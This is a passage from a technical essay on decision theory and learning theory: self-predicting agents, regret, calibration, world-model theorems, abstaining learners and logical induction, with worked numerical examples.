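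Ignoring small delays, the shortfall is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 after staying and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after jumping. The condition fails because the second shortfall is 20% greater than the first, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the condition allows a difference of only about 1%. In effect, the condition requires the agent to know already that it would behave sensibly after an action it has never taken.

AIXI would jump, because it plans to swim and assumes that it will carry out its plan. That assumption fails when something interferes with its actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it acts badly there. A modified AIXI can also learn this by recalculating what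 it would have chosen at each past step and treating any difference from the action it actually took as an effect of the environment.

### What reflective oracles solve

Self-AIXI's other assumption is that its mixture contains its own policy. This is an example of a grain of truth assumption, which requires the agent's hypotheses to include the truth, and here the truth includes the agent itself. As with joint AIXI, the agent's policy is normally too hard to compute to be one of its hypotheses, and Catt and colleagues give no example that satisfies the assumption. Wyeth points out that reflective oracles can supply one. When the agent and its hypotheses can all consult the same oracle, the agent's policy is simple enough to be one of the hypotheses.

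The oracle makes the agent's forecasts converge along the histories the agent produces, but the agent in "sink or swim" still does not jump. Wyeth tried to solve this problem with a theorem about self-trust, which stated that an agent acts almost optimally if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that it will go on choosing actions in the same way. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of what follows an action it does not take. Wyeth also doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

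Meulemans and colleagues also use reflective oracles. Their agents learn about "universes" that contain both the agent and its environment, and their hypotheses include every computable universe. When several such agents interact, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is almost the best response to its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate along the histories the agents produce, but may be inaccurate about histories that don't occur.

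In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If two copies of an agent have always defected, neither has seen what happens when it cooperates. Whether each expects its copy to cooperate when it does depends on its prior and on what it can infer from other situations. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favoring simple universes helps, because a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

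### The price of random exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, remove the off-policy condition by making Self-AIXI choose actions at random a small fraction τ of the time. They prove that the agent then comes within a small margin, which depends on τ, of optimal behaviour. The agent's hypotheses still have to contain a grain of truth.

Random choices help because they give every sequence of actions some chance of occurring. With two actions and τ = 0.01, each action has a probability of at least 0.005 at every step, so a particular sequence of three has a probability of at least 1 in 8 million. The error in the agent's forecasts for that sequence can then be at most about 8 million times its error on the histories it produces. The bound on loss from the largest density ratio uses the same argument. The factor is enormous but finite, so as the error on the agent's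 own histories shrinks to zero, the error for that sequence does too. In "sink or swim", the agent eventually jumps by chance and learns that it swims.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward following each action without modelling the environment. With random exploration and a grain of truth, it too comes within a small margin of the optimum on its own histories. But on a history that another policy produced, it can fail where AIXI would succeed. It learns how much reward followed each action when the other policy made the later choices, causing the same predictor-policy incoherence as in the chess sacrifice.

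An agent exploring at random is as likely to try an irreversible action as a safe one. If one of the two actions always leads to a trap, an agent with τ = 0.01 has a 99% chance of taking it within about 920 steps, even if it correctly predicts the result. Kim and Lee's theorem still holds afterwards, because it compares the agent only with the best it can do from inside the trap.

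## When do good predictions guarantee good decisions?

Someone deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella has an easier problem than the commuter or the swimmer. They know how much they mind getting wet and how much they mind carrying an umbrella for nothing. By evening they know whether it rained, whatever they decided, and their decision doesn't affect later weather. An agent in this position always has data about the actions it didn't take. Even so, good predictions guarantee good decisions only under certain conditions.

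The usual measure of success here is regret. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action aₜ, then sees the state θₜ and receives the payoff U(aₜ, θₜ). Its regret per round is

regret = max over a of (1/T) Σ [U(a, θₜ) − U(aₜ, θₜ)],

where a is a single action repeated in every round. Suppose it rained on 60 days out of 100, and the person's choice matched the weather on 55 of the 100. Carrying an umbrella every day would have matched on 60, so the regret is 0.05 per day.

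### Acting on a perfect model

*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that forecasts the state with a next-symbol predictor and then plays a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under the forecast. If the predictor has learned the true probabilities, no action has a higher expected payoff than the best response in any round, so no fixed action chosen in advance can do better on average.

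Mohri and colleagues state this result as zero expected regret, but their proof covers only actions chosen in advance. The best action in hindsight is harder to match. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, every guesser averages 50 correct guesses, while the more common side comes up about 54 times on average. The expected regret is therefore about 0.04 per toss, although nobody could have predicted better. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of tosses.

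The result also applies only when the states come from the distribution the model learned. A stronger guarantee would limit regret on every possible sequence, including one chosen by an opponent to make the agent fail.

### A guessing game against an opponent

Suppose an opponent secretly chooses heads or tails in each round, and the agent scores a point for guessing correctly. The agent uses a simple frequency model, known as the Pólya urn model, which gives heads a probability of

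(1 + heads so far) / (2 + rounds so far).

The agent guesses the more probable side, or heads if both are equally probable. An opponent who knows this rule can work out every guess and play the other side. The last column of the table shows the expected score of an agent that randomises its guesses.

| Round | Model's probability of heads | Best response | Opponent plays | Points for best response | Expected points if randomised |
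|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/3 | tails | heads | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | heads | 0 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1/2 | heads | tails | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3/7 | tails | heads | 0 | 0.41 |

The best responses score 0, while guessing heads every time would have scored 3. A better model would not help, because the opponent can work out any deterministic response in advance. One side must come up in at least half of the rounds, so regret averages at least 1/2 per round.

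The randomising agent uses the same model, but picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(√T × expected payoff of the action).

The randomising agent scores 2.6 points on average over the six rounds. If an opponent knows the agent's probabilities but not its actual guess, the best it can do in any single round is play the side the agent is less likely to guess, which produces the same sequence. Over 100 rounds, the randomising agent scores about 45.7 on average, compared with 0 for the best responses and 50 for a constant guess.

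Mohri and colleagues prove that an agent that randomises in this way has low regret on every sequence. With A actions, its regret per round is at most a constant times (log T + log A)/√T. The method closely resembles Hedge, an algorithm that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total past payoff. In the guessing game, always guessing the same side can do well only if the opponent plays that side more often, and the frequency model then reflects the imbalance.

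Randomising doesn't lead to good decisions with every model. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 1/3 in every round, regardless of earlier rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, the randomising agent would guess heads only about 3% of the time, so an opponent who always played heads would beat it in almost every round.

### A small change that protects a model

Mohri and colleagues show how to protect any model that can use the whole history. Their procedure tracks how two agents would have done so far, one responding to the original model and the other to the frequency model. It uses the original predictions until the first agent's regret exceeds the second's by more than a set margin, then switches to the frequency model for the rest of the game.

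The change hardly affects predictions on the data the original model was built for. If the states come from the original model's distribution, the procedure will almost never switch. The probabilities that the old and new models assign to any set of sequences differ by at most A × T^−α, where A is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds, and the designer chooses α. With two actions, 10,000 rounds and α = 1, the difference is at most 0.0002.

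However, the protection takes time to work. With the same settings in the guessing game, the margin is so wide at first that the procedure can't switch before about round 150. The margin is still 0.39 points per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.13 after 10,000.

Prediction error on the original data is therefore almost useless for judging whether an opponent could exploit the model. Two versions may make nearly identical predictions on those data even though only one is exploitable. For the same reason, a model cannot learn the protected behaviour from ordinary training data.

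Mohri and colleagues therefore added extra sequences to the training data when they trained small transformers on streams of 1,024 bits. In the original data, each bit was 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half of the stream and 2/3 in the second half. They generated the extra sequences from the frequency model and kept those on which a transformer trained on the original data had high regret. They trained the new transformer only on the part of each extra sequence after the regret became high, so that it would keep the original predictions until then.

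They tested the new transformer on eight sources of bits, including some whose probabilities drifted up and down, and its regret was close to zero or negative on all of them. On the original source its regret was about −0.16, the same as for the unprotected transformer. The value is negative because both transformers switch from guessing 0 to guessing 1 halfway through, which no fixed guess can do. The two transformers' probabilities for the next bit differed by about 0.02 on average, not much more than the 0.016 between two unprotected transformers trained from different random starts.

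### When the model sees only recent symbols

Many predictors can use only a limited number of recent symbols, called the context. Mohri and colleagues prove that some of these cannot be protected by a small change. A predictor that sees only the last two bits illustrates why. Suppose the first two bits are random, and one of these rules then determines every later bit:

| Last two bits | Next bit under rule A | Next bit under rule B |
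|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

Rule A produces the repeating pattern 0011. Rule B produces all zeros, all ones or an alternating sequence, depending on how the stream starts. Under either rule, all four pairs of bits are equally likely at any point, so the last two bits contain no information about which rule produced them.

A predictor built for rule A is perfect on its own data but wrong about every later bit under rule B. To do better under rule B, it would have to give different predictions for the same pairs, which would make it less accurate under rule A. A predictor with access to the whole history would change its predictions in response to its mistakes.

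The theorem extends this to a context half as long as the sequence. For some models, every altered version with the same context either changes the probability of some set of sequences by more than 1/24 or has regret above 1/24 on some sequence. In the example, adding a third bit to the context solves the problem because it reveals which rule produced the latest bit. In general, if the context is d symbols longer, the achievable regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d.

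### Unbiased on the rounds where each action is chosen

An agent can keep the simple best response instead of randomising, but it then needs forecasts that are more than accurate on average. Calibration is a stronger requirement. If forecasts are calibrated, the event happens on 40% of the days with a forecast of 40%, for example. But an agent that compares several forecasts can still choose badly when each one is calibrated separately.

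Suppose a trader sets up a stall each day at either the beach or the market, and wants to sell out. Half of all days are quiet and half are busy. The forecaster takes account of this for the market but not for the beach:

| Type of day | Forecast for beach | True chance at beach | Forecast for market | True chance at market | Trader chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% | beach |
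| Busy | 50% | 70% | 60% | 60% | market |

Every forecast is calibrated. The beach forecast is always 50%, and a stall there would sell out on half of all days. The market forecasts are exactly right. Yet the trader chooses the worse place every day and sells out on only 45% of days. Always going to the same place, whether beach or market, would have given 50%, and reversing every choice would have given 55%.

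The forecasts guide the trader's choice, and their errors vary with that choice. When the trader goes to the beach, the beach forecast is 20 points too high. When the trader goes to the market, the market forecast is correct but the beach forecast is 20 points too low, so the trader doesn't realise that the beach would be better.

Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023) prove in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* that forecasts that are unbiased on the rounds where the agent chooses each action are enough to limit its swap regret. Swap regret is how much the agent could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, such as going to the market on all the days when it went to the beach. Low swap regret implies low regret against any fixed action, because the agent could replace all its actions with the same one.

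The proof uses the rounds in which the agent chose some action a. In each of them, the forecast payoff of a was at least as high as that of any alternative b. If the forecasts are unbiased on these rounds, the average forecast payoffs of a and b equal their average actual payoffs, so a was at least as good as b on average. The same reasoning applies to every pair of actions, so replacing one action with another wherever it was chosen would not have raised the agent's average payoff.

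The argument requires accurate forecasts for the alternatives as well as the chosen action. It also requires each payoff to be linear in the predicted quantity. Expected payoffs are always linear in the probabilities of the possible outcomes, so forecasting those probabilities meets this condition. If the forecasts have small biases, the swap regret is at most proportional to the sum of the biases over these groups of rounds.

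This requirement can be much easier to meet than full calibration. Suppose a forecaster predicts ten quantities and rounds each to one of ten levels. Full calibration requires accuracy on each of the 10 billion possible combinations, but an agent with three actions needs the forecasts to be unbiased on only three groups of rounds. Noarov and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that achieves this even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. The average bias in each group shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size.

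The same forecasts can serve several agents if the algorithm includes each agent's groups. Serving every possible agent is harder. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the number of groups can become extremely large when the forecasts cover several quantities.

An agent can have low swap regret without using all the available information. A forecaster who gave both places a 50% chance every day would be unbiased on the trader's chosen days. The trader might then always go to the beach and sell out half the time. He would have no swap regret, because switching to the other place would not help. Someone who could tell quiet days from busy ones would sell out on 55% of days. Noarov and colleagues address this by also requiring unbiased forecasts on groups of days defined by other known facts, such as whether the day is busy.

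### How much calibration errors cost

A calibration error does harm only when it changes a decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between forecast and frequency, is 0.2. But a person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 50% loses nothing, because correct forecasts would lead to the same decisions.

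A smaller error can do more harm if it puts the prediction on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose another forecaster predicts a 51% chance of rain every day and it rains on 41% of days. The ECE is 0.1, but the same person carries an umbrella every day and matches the weather 41% of the time, when never carrying one would match it 59% of the time.

Hu and Wu measure calibration by its effect on payoffs. For a given decision, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if the agent responded to how often the event actually occurred at each forecast value, instead of to the forecast itself. The calibration decision loss, or CDL, is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. A low CDL therefore limits how much any agent with payoffs in that range loses on average by trusting the forecasts.

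The first forecaster has a positive CDL, because someone with different payoffs would lose by trusting the forecasts. Suppose a person gets 1 for having an umbrella in the rain, 0 for getting wet, 1 for having no umbrella on a dry day, and 0.4 for carrying one on a dry day. This person should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 37.5%, so they carry one when the forecast is 40%. The true chance on those days is 20%, so carrying the umbrella gives an average payoff of 0.52, while leaving it at home would give 0.8. Averaged over all days, the loss is 0.14.

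Hu and Wu prove that the CDL lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. It is often much smaller than the ECE because, for any one decision, most errors are too far from the threshold to matter. Suppose a forecaster makes equal numbers of predictions at 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, and every forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.1. For a person with a 50% threshold, only forecasts within 10 points of 50% can lead to a wrong decision, so the average loss is at most 0.02.

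This difference helps when forecasts must be reliable on every sequence. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL is at most proportional to log T/√T, a rate that no algorithm can guarantee for the ECE. The algorithm must choose its forecasts partly at random, for the same reason as the agent in the guessing game. An opponent who could work out each forecast would make it rain whenever the forecast was at most 50% and keep it dry otherwise, which would give an ECE of at least 1/2.

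But the CDL is hard to measure. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each forecast appears only once in a sample, so the observed frequency after it is either 0% or 100%. The CDL calculated from the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, even though the true CDL is 0.

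Bairaktari and colleagues solve this by having the agent round each forecast before responding. Many forecasts then share the same value, so the sample contains enough cases to check them. They use this idea to develop a measure that limits swap regret for every decision. A tester can estimate the measure at close to the best possible rate.

### Does good behaviour require good predictions?

These theorems give conditions under which good predictions lead to good decisions. Others address the converse, whether an agent that acts well must have learned to predict its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They use "world model" to mean estimates of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

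Their proof recovers these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and a researcher tells a robot to either raise its left arm first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or raise its right arm first and then have it open more than k times. The arm it raises shows which result the robot treats as more likely. When the researcher repeats this with different values of k, a perfect agent raises its right arm if k is 29 or lower and its left arm if k is 30 or higher, which shows that the probability is about 30%.

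A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem allows some failures. Let n be the largest number of steps, or sub-goals, in the agent's goals. Suppose it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If the true transition probability is p, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The goal with 100 presses has 201 steps, one for raising an arm and two for each press and its result. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.3, the error is at most about 0.05. For an event with probability 0.001, the error is at most about 0.003, which is three times the probability. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent may therefore be competent at all these goals without ever having learned about some rare transitions.

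The theorem's main assumption concerns the range of goals. The proof needs only a small set, but those goals have to cover every transition, including the results of actions the agent would not normally choose. The commuter who avoids the new route would wrongly bet that it is slow on most days, so the theorem does not apply to that commuter. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent traps.

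Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on goals that the agent must reach immediately after its first action sets no useful limit on the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that always pulls the better of two levers behaves the same whether they work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, agents were trained on records of random behaviour, and their world models were then recovered. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. They were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

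Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. Even an agent that randomises must therefore learn about its environment to succeed at all these goals.

### What competent behaviour leaves undetermined

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumption further, to low average regret over a range of tasks. The argument reduces each prediction to a bet on whether an event will happen. Let m be the distance of the event's probability from 1/2, and w the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. The agent's regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is

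w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the event has a 90% chance of happening, an agent with a regret of 5% makes the worse bet only 5.6% of the time. If the chance is 51%, even an agent that always makes the worse bet has a regret of only 3.9%. An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, but it doesn't need to know whether a close case is above or below 50%.

The average error can also be small when a few estimates are very wrong. An environment like the one in Richens and colleagues' experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With an average error of 0.001, two of the estimates could be completely wrong, giving a probability of 0 to a transition that always happens.

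Simple bets do not reveal exact probabilities either. An agent should bet on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%, so a perfect agent makes the same bet in both cases. Nayebi shows how to recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varying that chance. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.15. This method also works when the agent cannot see the full state.

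In that case the agent needs memory as well as predictions. If two histories require confident bets in opposite directions but the agent's memory treats them as the same, the agent must do badly after at least one of them. The predictor that saw only two bits had this problem, because the same two bits required opposite predictions under the two rules.

An agent can know perfectly what each action does and still not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Nayebi gives two models of an environment with a hidden coin and actions 0 and 1. In one, the result is always the coin's value. In the other, action 0 gives the coin's value and action 1 gives the opposite. Each action produces each result half the time in both models, so no experiment with the actions can distinguish them. But if an agent takes action 0 and sees a 1, action 1 would also have given a 1 in the first model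 but a 0 in the second.

Richens and colleagues add that an agent can achieve many goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of how its data arise.

An agent does not necessarily plan with the world model that a researcher can recover from its choices. The theorem of Richens and colleagues establishes only that the agent's policy contains the information in that model. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model does guide the agent, and ask how well the agent's past behaviour predicts its choices in a new environment. They find that past behaviour sets limits on what the agent will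 do, sometimes ruling out an action, but in general does not determine its choice.

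## Does learning on cases that can be checked carry over to cases that cannot?

The person with the umbrella finds out every evening whether it rained. For many other questions, nobody finds out the answer, or finding it is impractical. A system that learns from known answers trains only on cases that someone could check. The other cases have an infinite density ratio, so low training error puts no limit on the error for them.

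### Three situations

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes three situations by how well we can test the behaviour that matters. In each, a larger system has a component, such as a prediction engine, that has to be learned because it is too complex to specify by hand.

In the first situation, the component affects the rest of the system only through behaviour that is easy to test. For example, a predictor might forecast how a person would answer a question after a few minutes' thought, and the system might use an answer drawn from that forecast. If two predictors disagree substantially, we can find out which is better by asking the person. Another example is a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. We can check its solution by putting the values into the formula. But this check may not be enough if the system uses the values themselves, and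 not just the fact that a solution exists, because some correct solutions might make the rest of the system behave badly.

In the second situation, we can't test the behaviour that matters, only something analogous. Suppose the system must predict what a person would answer after ten weeks of thought, but we can test its predictions only for periods shorter than two weeks. Or suppose it must estimate numbers that would take too long to compute, and we can test it only on numbers we can compute. Success on the easier cases gives some reason for hope, but no direct evidence about the harder ones.

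In the third situation, the behaviour that matters is not even analogous to anything we can test. Taylor imagines an AI system that finds the concept "paperclip" in its model of the world and then tries to make as many paperclips as possible. We could test the concept by having the system predict what pictures of paperclips look like. But a concept that means "anything that looks like a paperclip in a picture" would pass the same test and could lead to very different plans for a factory. Taylor sees the same problem in learning human values. We can test a model's predictions of what people do, but good predictions don't show that the model has identified what people value.

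### Checking a sample of the questions

In the first situation, the person could answer any of the questions, so random sampling can defeat the filter. Suppose a system answers 10,000 questions on the person's behalf and also asks the person 100 of them, chosen at random. The 100 are a fair sample, so the density ratio is 1. A predictor that is wrong on 5% of the questions has a 0.6% chance of getting all 100 right. As with Ortega's universal imitator, this works only if nothing reveals in advance which questions the person will answer.

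Random checks can easily miss rare mistakes, as with the tests on random sums. Active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask, can do better by focusing on questions where plausible predictors disagree. Taylor calls behaviour testable if we can start with ten candidate components, only one of them good, and with some extra effort produce a component about as good as that one. If the good candidate is always right and the system asks the person whenever the remaining candidates disagree, each answer eliminates at least one of the others, so nine answers are enough.

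A learner that can invent its own questions may ask strange ones that teach it little. According to the Arbital article *Reliable prediction*, one remedy is to have it choose only among questions drawn from a realistic model of what people ask.

### A predictor that abstains when its candidates disagree

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced KWIK, a framework for learners that may abstain but must not make mistakes. For each question, the learner either predicts the answer or outputs "I don't know", and it receives the true answer only when it abstains. The questions can come in any order, even one that an opponent chooses.

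With a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, a simple method works:

1. Keep every candidate that agrees with all the answers seen so far.
2. If all the remaining candidates give the same answer to a new question, predict that answer.
3. If they disagree, abstain, see the true answer and discard every candidate that got it wrong.

The correct rule always stays on the list, so a unanimous prediction is never wrong. Each abstention removes at least one candidate, so a learner with N candidates abstains at most N − 1 times.

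Carrying in addition shows how this approach handles rare cases. Suppose the five candidates are the full rule and four shorter rules, which check 0, 1, 2 or 3 columns to the right and assume no carry if those columns don't settle the question. The learner abstains at most four times. If the first carry it meets comes across three nines, all four short rules are wrong, and a single answer eliminates them. Even if this case comes after a million easy ones, the learner will still abstain, because the rules disagree. The earlier three-column predictor would decline every time it saw three nines, because it never learned from the answers.

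If the answers are partly random, one surprising result can't eliminate a candidate, so the learner needs more data. Estimating a coin's bias to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 tosses by a standard calculation, and the learner abstains on all of them.

Some infinite lists are also manageable. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a learner for quantities that are an exact weighted sum of n inputs, such as the price of a basket containing n kinds of fruit. The learner predicts a new basket's price if it can work it out from baskets it has already seen. Otherwise it abstains, which happens at most n times. If the prices contain random noise, the known limit on abstentions grows roughly as n³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is about 10 million, ignoring constants.

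Richer lists of candidates are much harder to learn from. For example, suppose a learner has to say whether each code it sees will open a lock with a 20-bit code. There are 1,048,576 candidates, one for each possible code. If the learner must never be wrong, it has to abstain on every new code until it sees the right one or has only one candidate left, which can take 1,048,575 abstentions. If it may be wrong once, it can answer "no" every time until its one mistake.

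Balsubramani describes a general method for allowing a few mistakes, which assumes that the learner sees the answer after every question. With N candidates and at most k mistakes, it abstains at most

(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1))

times. For any list of 1,048,576 candidates, allowing one mistake reduces the limit to 2,048 abstentions, and allowing three reduces it to 128. With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority if no more than 1,024 candidates dissent, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention therefore eliminates more than 1,024 candidates. If the majority is wrong, at most 1,024 candidates remain, and from then on the learner abstains at any disagreement. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for this kind of trade-off that also covers infinite lists. But a single mistake may be exactly what the designer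 wants to prevent.

Large neural networks make the problem worse. Listing every possible network would take far too much memory. If the candidates are flexible enough to fit any set of answers, then on each new question, some candidates that fit all the past answers will disagree, so the learner will never predict anything. According to Arbital, researchers have found it hard to prove that KWIK learning works for much beyond small finite lists and linear predictors.

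### Sentences too complex to evaluate

KWIK learning also needs someone to supply the answer whenever the learner abstains, which nobody can do in Taylor's second situation. Paul Christiano examines this case in Arbital's *Learning and logic*, using a short program f that would take far too long to run. The task is to estimate the probability that f outputs 1 for some input. More generally, a learner could train on logical sentences by guessing whether each is true and adjusting itself to reduce its log loss.

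A model can be trained to judge logical sentences only on those simple enough for someone to determine whether they are true. To use it on complex sentences, we would have to trust it where it has had no training and where we can't check its answers. Christiano finds it plausible that learning carries over in this way for simple functions such as multiplication, where trained networks sometimes handle much longer numbers than those they were trained on. But judging arbitrary logical sentences requires many different abilities, and Christiano would not be surprised if many models that did well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones.

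Training on our best guesses about the hard sentences does not solve the problem, because the model would learn to predict our guesses, including our mistakes.

Christiano suggests training on consistency instead. One learner, P, gives probabilities to sentences, while a second, A, searches for contradictions among them. For any two sentences φ and ψ, the probabilities should satisfy

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

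Suppose P gives φ a probability of 0.7 but gives the two cases that make up φ probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. P has made an error, because the two should add up to the probability of φ. We can penalise P for this without knowing whether φ is true, and A gets a reward for finding the error.

Small checks can add up to a check on something large. A can force P to be right about the result of a computation by going through it one step at a time. Or suppose P is confident that a property holds for 0, and that it holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. A can repeatedly halve the interval and needs only about 20 steps to find two neighbouring numbers where P believes the property holds for the first but doubts it for the second, which conflicts with P's confidence in the rule.

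The main difficulty is that the questions A selects may have little to do with the sentence we care about. P will always have some inconsistencies, and training makes it consistent only on the kinds of questions A selects. The training cases are therefore still selected, but by A rather than by whether they can be checked. Christiano considers several ways to reward relevant questions, finds no principled justification for any of them, and calls the scheme useless unless someone solves this problem.

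### Building hard problems from known answers

Another way to avoid the filter is to construct problems together with their answers. Someone who first chooses values for the variables can then write a long logical formula that those values satisfy, and know it has a solution without searching for one. A program could produce millions of training examples this way.

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove that this approach has a limit for NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is in coNP if every "no" has one. For the formulas, a solution is a certificate for "yes", but no known kind of short certificate for "no" covers every formula that has no solution. The theorem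 assumes that NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe.

The proof starts from any fast program that uses random bits to generate examples with correct labels. The bits used for each example serve as a certificate for its label, because anyone who has them can rerun the program and confirm that it produces that example with that label. Every generated "yes" and "no" therefore has a certificate, so classifying the generated examples is in both NP and coNP. If NP and coNP are different, no such task can be NP-hard. A generator for an NP-hard problem must then leave out some cases, and the ones it produces form an easier problem than the original.

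Yehuda and colleagues give the example of finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another. This problem is NP-hard in general, but a fast method exists for networks that can be drawn without crossing lines. If a generator produced only such networks, the training and test data would cover only the easy problem.

They also ran an experiment on an NP-complete database problem, deciding whether one query's results will always be included in another's. A slow theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs. A fast program then made 99 more examples from each pair by altering it in ways that preserve the label. After training on 15 million examples, a neural network correctly labelled 94.2% of new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537 million small pairs, and lower still on a balanced set of larger pairs that the theorem prover had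 labelled. The first test had hidden this drop in accuracy because its pairs came from the same generator as the training data.

The theorem does not show that the generated problem is trivial in general, although Yehuda and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the first bit of an example nearly always reveals its label. Nor does it show that a model trained on the easier problem must fail on the rest. A slow solver can label a small number of representative cases, and many applications need only the easier problem. The theorem covers only generators that supply labels, so it does not apply to reinforcement learning, where a system can propose a solution and get a reward if the solution works.

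### Answers that arrive late

Sometimes the answer arrives long after the prediction. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an ideal reasoner for this case. The reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical sentences while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is proved. By definition, no trader who runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited loss.

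Suppose the reasoner kept the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the statement was proved. The condition rules this out, so the price has to rise.

By the same argument, the reasoner learns patterns before it sees the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run as its input n grows. Running the program on n proves the statement "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2", but that proof may not arrive until long after day n. From some point on, the reasoner still gives the nth statement a probability close to 1 by day n. If it kept giving such statements too low a probability, a trader could buy them and collect the payout once they were proved. Here learning does carry over from checked cases to cases that nobody has checked yet, but the theorem's proof relies on every case being settled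 eventually. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the reasoner takes to learn the pattern.

A further theorem concerns bias. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the reasoner gives to the ith sentence on day i, let Tᵢ be 1 if that sentence is a theorem and 0 if not, and let the weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, pick out an infinite selection of the sentences. The average bias on that selection is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

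This approaches zero if a fast procedure selects the sentences and, roughly, each selected sentence can be settled before the reasoner has to predict the next one. The procedure may use the reasoner's own probabilities, for example to select every sentence the reasoner considers more likely than not.

Without timely feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the average bias keeps returning close to zero, and it can be large in between. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of π is even and false if it is odd, and the digits are too far along for the reasoner to compute in time. It should therefore give every sentence a probability of about 50%. But each cluster contains at least 90% of all the sentences so far, so at the end of a true cluster, at least 90% have been true and the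 average forecast is at least 40 points too low. After a false cluster, it is at least 40 points too high. The individual forecasts are still reasonable, because nobody with the same computing power could do better.

The stronger guarantee applies again if we select sentences far enough apart that we can compute the digit each one depends on before the next prediction. This guarantee doesn't cover questions whose answers we never learn, the ones that worry Christiano.

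### Easy training questions and hard test questions

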